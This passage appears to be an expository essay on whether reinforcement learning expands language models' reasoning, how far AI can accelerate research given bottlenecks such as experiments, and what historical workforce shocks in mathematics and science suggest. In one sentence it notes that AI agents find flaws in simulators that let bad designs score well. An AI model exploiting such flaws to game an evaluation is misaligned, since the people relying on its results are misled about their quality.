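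Later experiments found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each one within 64 attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest numbers in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training on 120 AIME problems, along with a hybrid of the two.

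| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

One attempt by the trained model did about as well as four by the base model. But 64 attempts by the trained model did only about as well as 128 by the base model, and by 256 attempts the trained model had no advantage. The ratio of attempts needed to make up for the base model's lower ability therefore fell as the number of attempts grew.

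Lost variety may be part of the reason. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average and the trained model in only 3.2, usually with "Alright, I have this problem". Some of the improvement was also shallow. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with the word "Alright" and changed nothing else, it closed 35% of the gap with the trained model in first-attempt accuracy.

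The hybrid's results suggest that training did more than make the model more reliable, and that it also taught useful choices whose value was partly hidden by the trained model's lack of variety. The hybrid generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models' top choices for the next word or word fragment differed, which happened about 4% of the time. With 256 attempts, it solved 6 percentage points more of the problems than either model alone. This lead was statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly missed significance over the base model. The hybrid also had to run both models, so each attempt took more compute.

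Another objection is that a correct answer may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and 1,024 would include it 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another AI model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Under this stricter test, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

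This weakens the evidence from AIME but doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. They had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand and found that, for most of them, the base model had reached the right answer by valid reasoning at least once. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Wen and colleagues used a small AI model as the judge, and it sometimes contradicted itself, although they ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts themselves.

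Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the totals hide real gains. Developers typically let a model try each training problem about eight times. If one attempt in eight succeeds, p is probably around 0.125, and 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. More training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts more alike. They tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable.

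They then changed the training to concentrate on problems that the model had not yet solved. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% for the base model to 63.3%, a gain of three problems in a 30-problem contest. On the three larger problem sets, pass@256 was at most 0.4 percentage points above the base model's. This is good evidence that training need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it expanded that range much.

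Training on unsolved problems is difficult because the usual method compares each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the model has nothing to learn from. Developers can get around this by rewarding partial progress. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using programming puzzles in a language they had invented so that the model could not have seen it. The model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary training did not help.

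The researchers then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, even if the program failed others. After this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model almost never succeeded. Then it suddenly worked out the strategy and eventually solved all 100 test puzzles. If p, the chance of success per attempt, was the same for every puzzle at first, 12,800 failures put it below about 0.02%, so a small gain in reliability can't easily explain the result. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a method it could not carry out before. But the training depended on a way to score partial progress, which mathematicians often lack when choosing a lemma.

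A more capable teacher can also provide the missing signal. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They showed it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, so this result is compatible with the original claim. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve.

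Differences in the difficulty of the training problems may explain much of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a tiny model from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. They controlled all its training data, so they knew which problems were new to it. They counted a solution only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems with two to ten operations. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones. Training on problems far beyond the model's ability brought no such gain.

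Known methods may be enough to solve longer problems of a familiar kind. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, by working backward from the result, or by using either method at random. They then used reinforcement learning to train each version on longer puzzles. The version taught both methods learned which one suited each puzzle and got at least 95% right. The versions taught only one method leveled off at about 50% to 60% and never discovered the other.

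## Why the return to intelligence depends on the slowest research task

Training can make a model better at solving problems, but solving problems is only part of research. A biologist with a brilliant idea for a drug still has to grow cells, wait for them to respond and find patients willing to try it. If those steps take as long as before, a biologist who thinks ten times as fast won't finish in a tenth of the time.

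Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggested borrowing an idea from economics to think about this. The marginal return to labor is what one more worker adds, and it depends on what else is available. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants people to ask the same question about intelligence, and guesses that five things limit its return:

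- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold each day, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend a forecast by only three days.
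- Human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws. For example, erasing one bit of information takes a certain minimum amount of energy.

Finding a proof requires no cells, patients or particle accelerators, so mathematics avoids most of these limits.

### The 1/s limit

Suppose a project takes a year. AI cannot speed up a share s of that time, but it makes everything else m times as fast. The project now takes s + (1 − s)/m years, so

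> speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

The speed-up stays below 1/s however large m becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists apply to programs that can only partly run in parallel.

The table compares a laboratory science with a search for proofs, using shares of research time that are assumed, not measured. Half the laboratory's time goes on experiments that AI can't speed up, while only 5% of the time in the search for proofs goes on slow work, such as people reading the results.

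| How much faster AI makes the rest | Laboratory science (s = 0.5) | Proof-finding (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 16.8 times |
| No limit | 2 times | 20 times |

AI that works 100 times as fast is hardly better for laboratory research than AI that works ten times as fast, because the experiments still take as long to run. The faster AI is more than twice as good for the search for proofs. Adding attention by running a thousand more copies of a model doesn't shorten the experiments either.

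The limit is very sensitive to the slow share, s, when s is small. If the slow share of proof-finding were 1% instead of 5%, the limit would be 100 instead of 20. A rough estimate of s is therefore enough to predict the limit for the laboratory, but not for mathematics.

### Jones's model of research tasks

A laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another, which the simple calculation ignores. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for this. (Charles Jones, who revised the growth equation in 1995, is a different economist.)

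In this model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make as much progress as possible. The rate of progress depends on an average of the laboratory's output on each task, and a number θ (theta) determines which kind of average. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one then rises to 1,000.

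| θ | Kind of average | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 500.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 31.6 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2.0 |
| Minus infinity | The smaller of the two | 1 |

If θ is negative, one slow task keeps the average low no matter how well the other goes. Jones works out how much faster progress becomes when machines get m times as productive at the tasks they already do:

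> speed-up = [s + (1 − s) × m^(−b)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here s is the share of the budget that goes to people. When θ is negative, b is positive, so m^(−b) shrinks towards zero as the machines improve, and the speed-up approaches s^(−1/b). The speed-up is therefore bounded if θ is negative and people still do some of the tasks, but has no upper limit if θ is zero or higher.

About two-thirds of research spending goes to people, according to the American and international statistics that Jones uses. With that share (s = 2/3) and θ = −1, machines that improve 100-fold make progress 2.04 times as fast, and infinitely good machines would make it 2.25 times as fast.

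This is more than the 1/s limit of 1.5 because the laboratory can move its money. Once the machine tasks cost almost nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people, who then get 1.5 times as much done. The machine tasks also stop pulling down the average, which multiplies progress by 1.5 again. If only the weakest task counted, the laboratory would gain only from moving its money, and the limit would be exactly 1/s.

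Even 2.25 may overstate the speedup from AI, because the machines in the model include microscopes, telescopes and centrifuges. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

AI that takes over more of the tasks people do now would help much more. With the same θ and the same budget shares, and assuming that machines become infinitely good at everything they do, the limits are:

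| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Limit on the speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| All | No limit |

No matter how intelligent it was, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to speed up progress tenfold. These figures describe the initial jump in the pace of research. Some of that gain later disappears if ideas get harder to find.

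The results depend heavily on θ. Jones cites an earlier study he coauthored, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a typical value of about −1. But that study compared teams of different people, not laboratories with different machines, and nobody knows whether θ would stay the same if machines became a million times better.

Jones also argues that a computer can finish in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that speeding up one task has limited effects, but weaker evidence about AI that could also choose the question and interpret the answer.

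Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, instead multiply the productivity of four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test and testing it. A tenfold improvement in any one stage therefore makes progress ten times as fast, even if the other three don't improve. They too warn of bottlenecks, but in their model a weak stage lowers the rate of progress without capping it. Whether the return to intelligence is bounded thus depends partly on whether the productivities of research tasks should be multiplied or averaged, and there is little direct evidence to settle this.

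### Where exceptional ability helps most

Intelligence is also worth more on some questions than on others. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) study a manager who has plenty of routine knowledge workers but few geniuses. Routine workers extrapolate from existing knowledge, like a junior doctor applying a standard diagnosis. Geniuses can work out the answer to any question afresh, but this costs more the further the question is from anything already known.

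In the model, a perfect answer is worth 1, and questions lie at distances between 0 and 0.5 from the one known answer. Suppose routine workers' answers lose value steadily with distance and become worthless at 0.25. At 0.05, a routine answer is worth 0.8 and a genius's answer, after costs, might be worth 0.995, so using the genius adds only about 0.2. At 0.25, the genius's answer is worth 0.875, all of it gain because the routine answer is worth nothing. At 0.5, the routine answer is still worthless, but the gain falls to 0.5 because the genius's answer is worth less.

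The manager should therefore send the geniuses to questions about 0.25 from the known answer, where routine workers have to give up. Easy questions waste the geniuses' ability, and the most distant ones cost too much. If a genius's costs rise steeply enough, the best questions are somewhat closer to the known answer. Hiring more routine workers would not help with any question beyond 0.25.

Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are somewhat less efficient than human ones. At first, routine workers keep their old questions, the AI takes over questions of medium difficulty, and human geniuses move to the most distant ones. Later, managers reassign everyone, and AI may replace the routine workers entirely.

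Human geniuses still work on the hardest questions only because the model assumes they are at least as efficient as the AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that assumption doubtful in mathematics. Each new answer in the model is also temporary, so it never becomes the starting point for another question. That may be reasonable for a law firm, but in science much of an exceptional result's value comes from the further results it makes possible.

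### Why laboratories differ from mathematics

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow these down to 40. The program chooses six to make in the laboratory, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. If the agents proposed 100,000 compositions, the laboratory could still test only two.

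Medicine can be slower still. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite advances in computer-aided design. Clinical trials are a major reason. Doctors may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment for a chronic disease works, however quickly it was designed. A plant breeder testing a drought-resistant crop has to wait at least one growing season.

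In mathematics, an agent can propose an object, check it and use the result in its next attempt, all on a computer. DeBardeleben's example is the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. A public table lists the records for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and October 7, 2026, contributors set 192 new records, improving 80 of the 126. The table's history is incomplete, and the burst of records doesn't by itself prove that AI was the cause, but it does show how quickly a field can advance when computers do both the searching and the checking.

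### Two explanations of the same forecast

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and predicts that they would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* gets the same number from the 1/s limit. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the one before, then s is 0.1 and the limit is ten.

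The figures match, but the explanations nearly contradict each other. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, AI speeds up routine work, and insights limit the pace of research. Amodei expects AI to speed up insights at least tenfold, with experiments limiting the pace. One of his reasons is that a small number of researchers, often the same ones repeatedly, make most of the major discoveries in biology. Another is that many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

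The CRISPR delay is decent evidence that biology lacked insight as well as experiments. Repeated success by the same people is weaker evidence, since success also attracts money and students.

The tenfold limit in *The Novelty Bottleneck* is a limit on what more attention can achieve, because extra agents cannot shorten a chain in which each insight depends on the last. But the paper accepts that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year's worth of insights in a few days. A more intelligent AI might also need fewer steps. The tenfold limit rests on an assumed split between 90% and 10%, so its agreement with Amodei's forecast doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right.

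*The Novelty Bottleneck* is mostly about people who direct AI agents. It divides a task into many small decisions, some so new that the agent can't guess what its user wants. The user has to specify those, check the output and correct mistakes, so doubling the size of a task doubles the human effort. In a simulation where 30% of the decisions were new, a better agent reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still doubled when the task did.

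The simulation only shows what follows from the paper's assumptions, one of which is that people must inspect the output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* exempts work that a machine can check, such as mathematical proofs.

### Whether abler researchers can remove the bottleneck

These limits all assume that the slow part of research takes a fixed amount of time. Amodei expects intelligence to shorten it over time, for example through a new test on cells that replaces experiments on animals. In the illustrative laboratory, experiments take half the total time, so the limit is a twofold speedup. If researchers chose their experiments well enough to need only a fifth as many, experiments would take 10% of the original total, and the limit would rise to tenfold.

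More effective drugs could also make trials shorter. Amodei argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. As a rule of thumb, if a drug works twice as well, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients to detect its effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, much faster than usual.

Inventors removed one of biology's bottlenecks when they cut the cost of sequencing a human genome by several orders of magnitude. But drug development kept getting more expensive even as the tools for designing drugs improved.

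Simulations can replace some experiments, though Tomašev and colleagues recommend using them to screen candidates rather than as a substitute for experiments. Most simulators are approximate, and AI agents are good at finding flaws in them that let a bad design score well. *Scaling Science* (2026) proposes using independent physical measurements to correct the methods used to judge candidates, so some laboratory work would still be needed.

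DeBardeleben accepts that capable agents would make it easier to choose experiments and analyze the results, but argues that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement nobody has made. This is a strong argument that some experiments will always be necessary, but not that science will need as many as it does now. Amodei also expects some delay to remain, and is very skeptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year.

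### How much discovery has sped up so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared several fields in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, using data up to August 2026. The paper covers changes in the pace of discovery whether or not anyone had credited them to AI.

| Kind of discovery | Example of a measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in all of 2025, 39 by August 5, 2026 |
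| Software vulnerabilities | Flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in all of 2025, 342 by August 4, 2026 |
| Mathematics | Combinatorics papers posted online per month | 377 in January 2026, 743 in July |
| Mathematics | Problems on five well-known lists | AI helped solve three in 2026 |
| Optimization | Seven long-running records, including the strength of a chess program | No clear change of pace |

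METR concluded that vulnerability discovery had accelerated sharply and that mathematics probably had too, but it found no clear change in optimization. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The number of reports can grow faster than the number of important discoveries. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that reported vulnerabilities rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The number known to have been exploited rose only 10%, although attackers often exploit a vulnerability months or years after it is reported.

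In mathematics, the number of papers measures activity better than discovery, and the lists of famous problems are too short to show a trend. The list of Erdős problems is longer, but its dates often show when the editor learned of a solution rather than when someone found it. METR's count also leaves out the later solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

METR's comparison cannot test whether laboratories hold science back, because people can do all three kinds of work largely on a computer. So slow experiments on cells or patients can't explain why chess programs improved at their usual pace while reports of software flaws multiplied. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI to find vulnerabilities, that some problems may suit AI better, or that companies may keep their best optimizations secret. A small s allows a large speed-up, but only if somebody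 uses AI that is good at the remaining tasks.

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, covered more of science by analyzing papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. As of June 2026, AI was the only large category with a clear surge in output, which had more than quadrupled in recent years. Papers with formal results contained no more theorems than before. Brand also had AI models review 4,800 proofs, and they found, if anything, more errors in papers from 2025 than in earlier ones.

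Counts like these would miss a single proof of a famous conjecture, and most of the papers predate the strongest models of 2026. But many of the errors looked easy for AI to catch, including mistakes in algebra. Brand suspects that many authors weren't asking AI to check their proofs.

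## What happened when the number or quality of researchers changed

Two political upheavals changed the mathematical workforce far more abruptly than AI has so far. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, including some of the best in the world. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians moved abroad. Mathematics did not suddenly become easier or harder in those years, so later changes in output probably had more to do with the changes in the workforce than with the difficulty of the problems.

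But both events changed the number of researchers and their ability at the same time, so economists have had to look for ways to separate the two. The International Mathematical Olympiad makes this easier because it measures ability before a career begins.

### Olympiad scores and later careers

Agarwal and Gaule used databases of doctorates and mathematical publications to trace all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. The contestants' average score was 16 out of a possible 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

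Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. An 11-point difference corresponds to an 11 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

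These figures partly measure attention, because high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians, and people in other careers, such as banking, generally don't publish theorems. Comparing only people with doctorates in mathematics reduces this problem. Gold medalists in this group published more than graduates of the ten top departments and were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians up to age 40. The gap in Fields Medals was much wider than the gap in papers, so ability may matter most for exceptional results.

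But that ratio depends on very few people. Only 145 gold medalists had doctorates in mathematics, and about nine of all the contestants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal. If the prize committee had made two or three different choices, the ratio would have changed considerably.

Among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely than those from rich countries to earn a doctorate in mathematics. They also had about 29% fewer publications and 43% fewer citations. The reported gaps of 34% and 56% come from reading logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages. The publication gap is as large as the gap associated with a 12-point difference in score, which is more than one standard deviation.

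So a talented teenager's country mattered about as much as a substantial difference in measured talent. The most likely reason is that fewer contestants from poor countries made careers in mathematics. Medalists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely to have academic jobs in mathematics, and Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that they had gone into other academic fields instead.

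But equal scores may not mean equal ability. Contestants from poor countries might train harder for the olympiad, or enter mainly to get into a good university. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge both possibilities but point out that rich countries probably have better training camps and materials.

If contestants from all the poorer countries had published at the same rate as those from rich countries, all contestants together would have produced about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. This estimate excludes people who never reached the contest. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but 48% of the contestants.

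In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang extend the argument to the international olympiads in other sciences, which together produce about 1,000 medalists a year. They conclude that these contests are also a powerful signal of exceptional talent.

### The dismissals in Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that forced Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including university professors, out of their jobs. Göttingen, perhaps the leading center of mathematics in the world, lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors. When the education minister asked the mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was doing there, Hilbert replied, "There is really none any more." The University of Berlin lost 5 of its 13 mathematics professors.

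Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, gives figures that show how different the loss looks depending on what one counts.

| What one counts | Share that belonged to the dismissed professors |
|---|---|
| Mathematics professors in 1933 | 18% |
| Papers in leading journals, 1925–1932 | 31% |
| Citations to those papers | 47% |

The dismissed professors had published about twice as many papers per person as those who stayed, and each paper received about twice as many citations, so a headcount would understate the loss by more than half. But the citation counts cover the 50 years after each paper appeared. Many of the dismissed professors had distinguished careers abroad, and their later fame may have drawn readers to their early work.

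Waldinger then studied the 690 students who earned doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' careers changed at departments that lost professors and at departments that did not. He also estimated the effects of the professors' quality and the number of students per professor separately.

The effects of department size and average quality can be separated because the two did not always change together. Aachen's technical university lost three of its seven mathematics professors, but those three had been cited less than their colleagues, so the department's average quality rose. In Göttingen, both size and average quality fell sharply.

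Waldinger found that the quality of the professors had a large effect. The table shows what happened when a department's average citations per professor rose by one standard deviation.

| Student's later career | Average for all students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
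| Received at least one citation | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Citations over a lifetime | 11.2 | +6.3 |

According to Times Higher Education, the students whose careers suffered most were those with highly cited supervisors.

This study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of teachers' ability. But eminent professors also have useful contacts and write influential letters of recommendation, and some students lost a supervisor halfway through a dissertation. German students typically changed universities about once, so some of the strongest may have avoided departments that had lost their best professors.

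The Soviet emigration offers a partial replication. American students with Soviet émigré advisers later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, even those at the same university. But good students may have sought out the émigrés, since advisers were not assigned at random.

Established professors seem to have depended much less on the people around them. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs. Those who lost colleagues, even very good ones, did not become less productive than those who lost none. Neither the number nor the ability of colleagues within a department had a detectable effect on productivity.

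The working-paper version of *Peer Effects in Science* did find that the quality of a professor's co-authors had a strong effect. Professors could work with people at other universities, while students depended mostly on their own department.

But comparing departments can't reveal a loss that affected all of them equally. If Göttingen stopped producing ideas that every German mathematician would have read about in journals, mathematicians in Munich would have suffered as much as those in Göttingen, and the comparison would show no difference.

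Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared how the loss of scientists and the bombing of buildings in the Second World War affected scientific output. A 10% loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. A 10% loss of buildings and equipment reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. Losing star scientists reduced output much more than losing others.

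These results are compatible with the finding that the remaining colleagues worked as well as before. When a star leaves, the department loses that person's papers, and it will continue to publish less if it can't hire anyone as good. Mathematics as a whole lost less than Germany did, because most of the dismissed professors emigrated and many continued their research elsewhere.

Buildings may also have mattered less than equipment does in science today. Baruffaldi and Gaessler note in *The returns to physical capital* (2026) that ordinary laboratory space and basic instruments are easy to replace because anyone can buy them. That is not true of a particle accelerator. The result probably applies better to mathematics than to most fields because mathematics needs so little equipment.

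The war in Ukraine has produced a similar pattern. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) conclude that research output has fallen mainly because of the loss of people, rather than of facilities. Their finding doesn't separate attention from ability, since research loses both when a scientist flees or joins the army.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

For decades, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact. The Soviet authorities opened foreign mail and required special permission to publish abroad. After *Pravda* accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin in 1936 of saving his best results for foreign journals, Soviet mathematicians began to publish almost entirely in Russian.

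The two countries came to specialize in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. So when the émigrés arrived, American specialists in integral equations had many new colleagues and competitors, while statisticians had hardly any.

Borjas and Doran used this difference as a natural experiment in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). They measured how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then compared how mathematicians with more and less overlap fared after 1992.

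The 336 émigrés who settled in the United States added about 1% to the 29,392 mathematicians already there, by the study's definition. But between 1992 and 2008 they published 27 papers each on average, against 7 for the Americans. The influx was therefore small in numbers but considerably larger in ability. It also brought knowledge that few Americans had, so the separate effects of numbers, ability and knowledge can't be isolated.

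Americans who had worked on the same subjects as the Soviets published less afterwards. Complete overlap was associated with 2.2 fewer papers per mathematician over 17 years than no overlap. Borjas and Doran describe this as a fall of about a third for the average American, but few Americans had close to complete overlap. Among those who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation with Soviet interests was only 0.09, which would imply a loss of about 0.2 papers.

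The quarter of Americans with the most overlap also wrote about 18% fewer papers that ranked in the top 10% by citations. For papers in the top 1%, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés produced about as many highly cited papers as before. They may have been unusually good to begin with, since the émigrés could choose their collaborators.

For mathematicians in the first ten years of their careers, complete overlap roughly tripled the risk that they would stop publishing in any given year, compared with no overlap. The effect was much smaller, and often statistically insignificant, among more experienced mathematicians.

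The effect on mathematical progress depends on whether total output rose. Borjas and Doran used two methods to estimate what would have happened without the émigrés. The first projected the Americans' pre-1992 publishing records forward to 1999. The second used their main statistical model to remove the effect of overlap, up to 2008.

| Yearly output | Expected without the influx | Americans | Émigrés | Change in the total, with 95% margin |
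|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 ± 371 |
| Papers, 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +284 ± 326 |
| Citations, 1992–2008 | 38,195 | 36,668 | 2,945 | +1,418 ± 4,629 |

Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' work roughly filled the gap left by the Americans, and they find no evidence of a large increase in the total. The first row supports this, because the total would have risen by 371, well outside the margin, if the émigrés had simply added their papers to everyone else's.

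The other two rows are far less informative. In both, the margin of error easily includes an increase of 433 papers, which would mean that the émigrés displaced nobody, and also no increase at all. In the growth equation, the longer-run figures fit a λ of 0 about as well as a λ of 1.

The first method was also inaccurate for the Americans whose interests were least like the Soviets', a group the influx should hardly have affected. It predicted that they would publish 901 papers a year, but they published 1,253. The method can therefore be wrong by 39% for reasons unrelated to the émigrés.

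### How fixed jobs and journal space can hide a gain

Mathematicians could have learned more even if the total number of papers had stayed the same. The number of full-time faculty in American mathematics departments with doctoral programs barely changed in the early 1990s, going from 6,008 to 6,147 in four years, and it fell at the most highly ranked departments. Harvard's president and the chairman of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused.

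So when a university hired an émigré, it often passed over somebody else. In the 1991–92 academic year, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty, and unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics reached 12%. Some of the young Americans who were passed over moved to universities with more teaching and less research, or left for Wall Street.

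The influx changed who did mathematics in America much more than how many people did it, so it is a poor test of what happens when a field gets more researchers. A foundation that paid for a hundred additional jobs would avoid this displacement, at least at first.

Journals impose a second limit. Suppose they have room for 1,000 papers a year and already receive more good ones than they can print. If émigrés submit 200 better papers, the journals will print those in place of 200 others. They still publish 1,000 papers, but the mathematics in them is better overall.

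Citation counts only partly capture improvements in the quality of the work. Mathematicians have limited time to read, so they may cite a new paper instead of an old one, and total citations will rise less than quality does. Borjas and Doran see a plausible but weak case that the United States ended up with slightly more interesting theorems. They also warn that a rejected proof might later have become the foundation for something more important.

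Some of the gains in knowledge would not have shown up in the totals. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then the Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers from before 1990 also rose by about 40% relative to its earlier trend. Americans could have read many of these papers earlier but often had not.

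One would expect this if the two groups had different blind spots. A hundred more Americans with the same training as those Diaconis had asked might not have helped.

Comparing other countries gives some idea of whether jobs or journals mattered more. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses for people with Soviet-like interests were generally larger where there were more émigrés and where mathematicians published more in international journals. These two factors accounted for about 80% of the differences in losses between the countries, but ten is a very small sample. Across 26 countries, they accounted for 17% to 37%.

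India received only eight émigrés, yet its most exposed mathematicians lost nearly as much output as the Americans did. Competition for jobs within India can't explain that, so competition for journal space is a more plausible explanation. In Israel the émigrés were equivalent to 12% of the existing mathematicians, by far the largest share anywhere, but the estimated loss was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

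### When eminent life scientists died

Biologists and medical researchers work in larger groups than mathematicians and depend more on grants and laboratories, so losing a leading figure might affect them differently. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. After the deaths, their co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

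An unexpected death has little to do with whether the field was running out of ideas, so this comparison separates the effect of losing a star from the state of the field better than most. But a co-author loses the star's working hours as well as the star's ability, and possibly access to grants and journals. The decline was greater among people who worked on similar topics, while being at the same university made little difference. This fits the German evidence, in which co-authors mattered but local colleagues did not.

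Azoulay and colleagues could measure only what happened when a star disappeared. They could not observe, as Borjas and Doran note, how the field would have developed if the star had never been there.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how whole fields changed after the deaths of 452 star scientists. Each star's collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Many of these scientists were newcomers who drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

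The newcomers had apparently stayed away while the star was alive. A field with a dominant researcher may look unpromising to an outsider, even if no one is deliberately keeping outsiders out. The star's collaborators may also have controlled some of the grants and journals.

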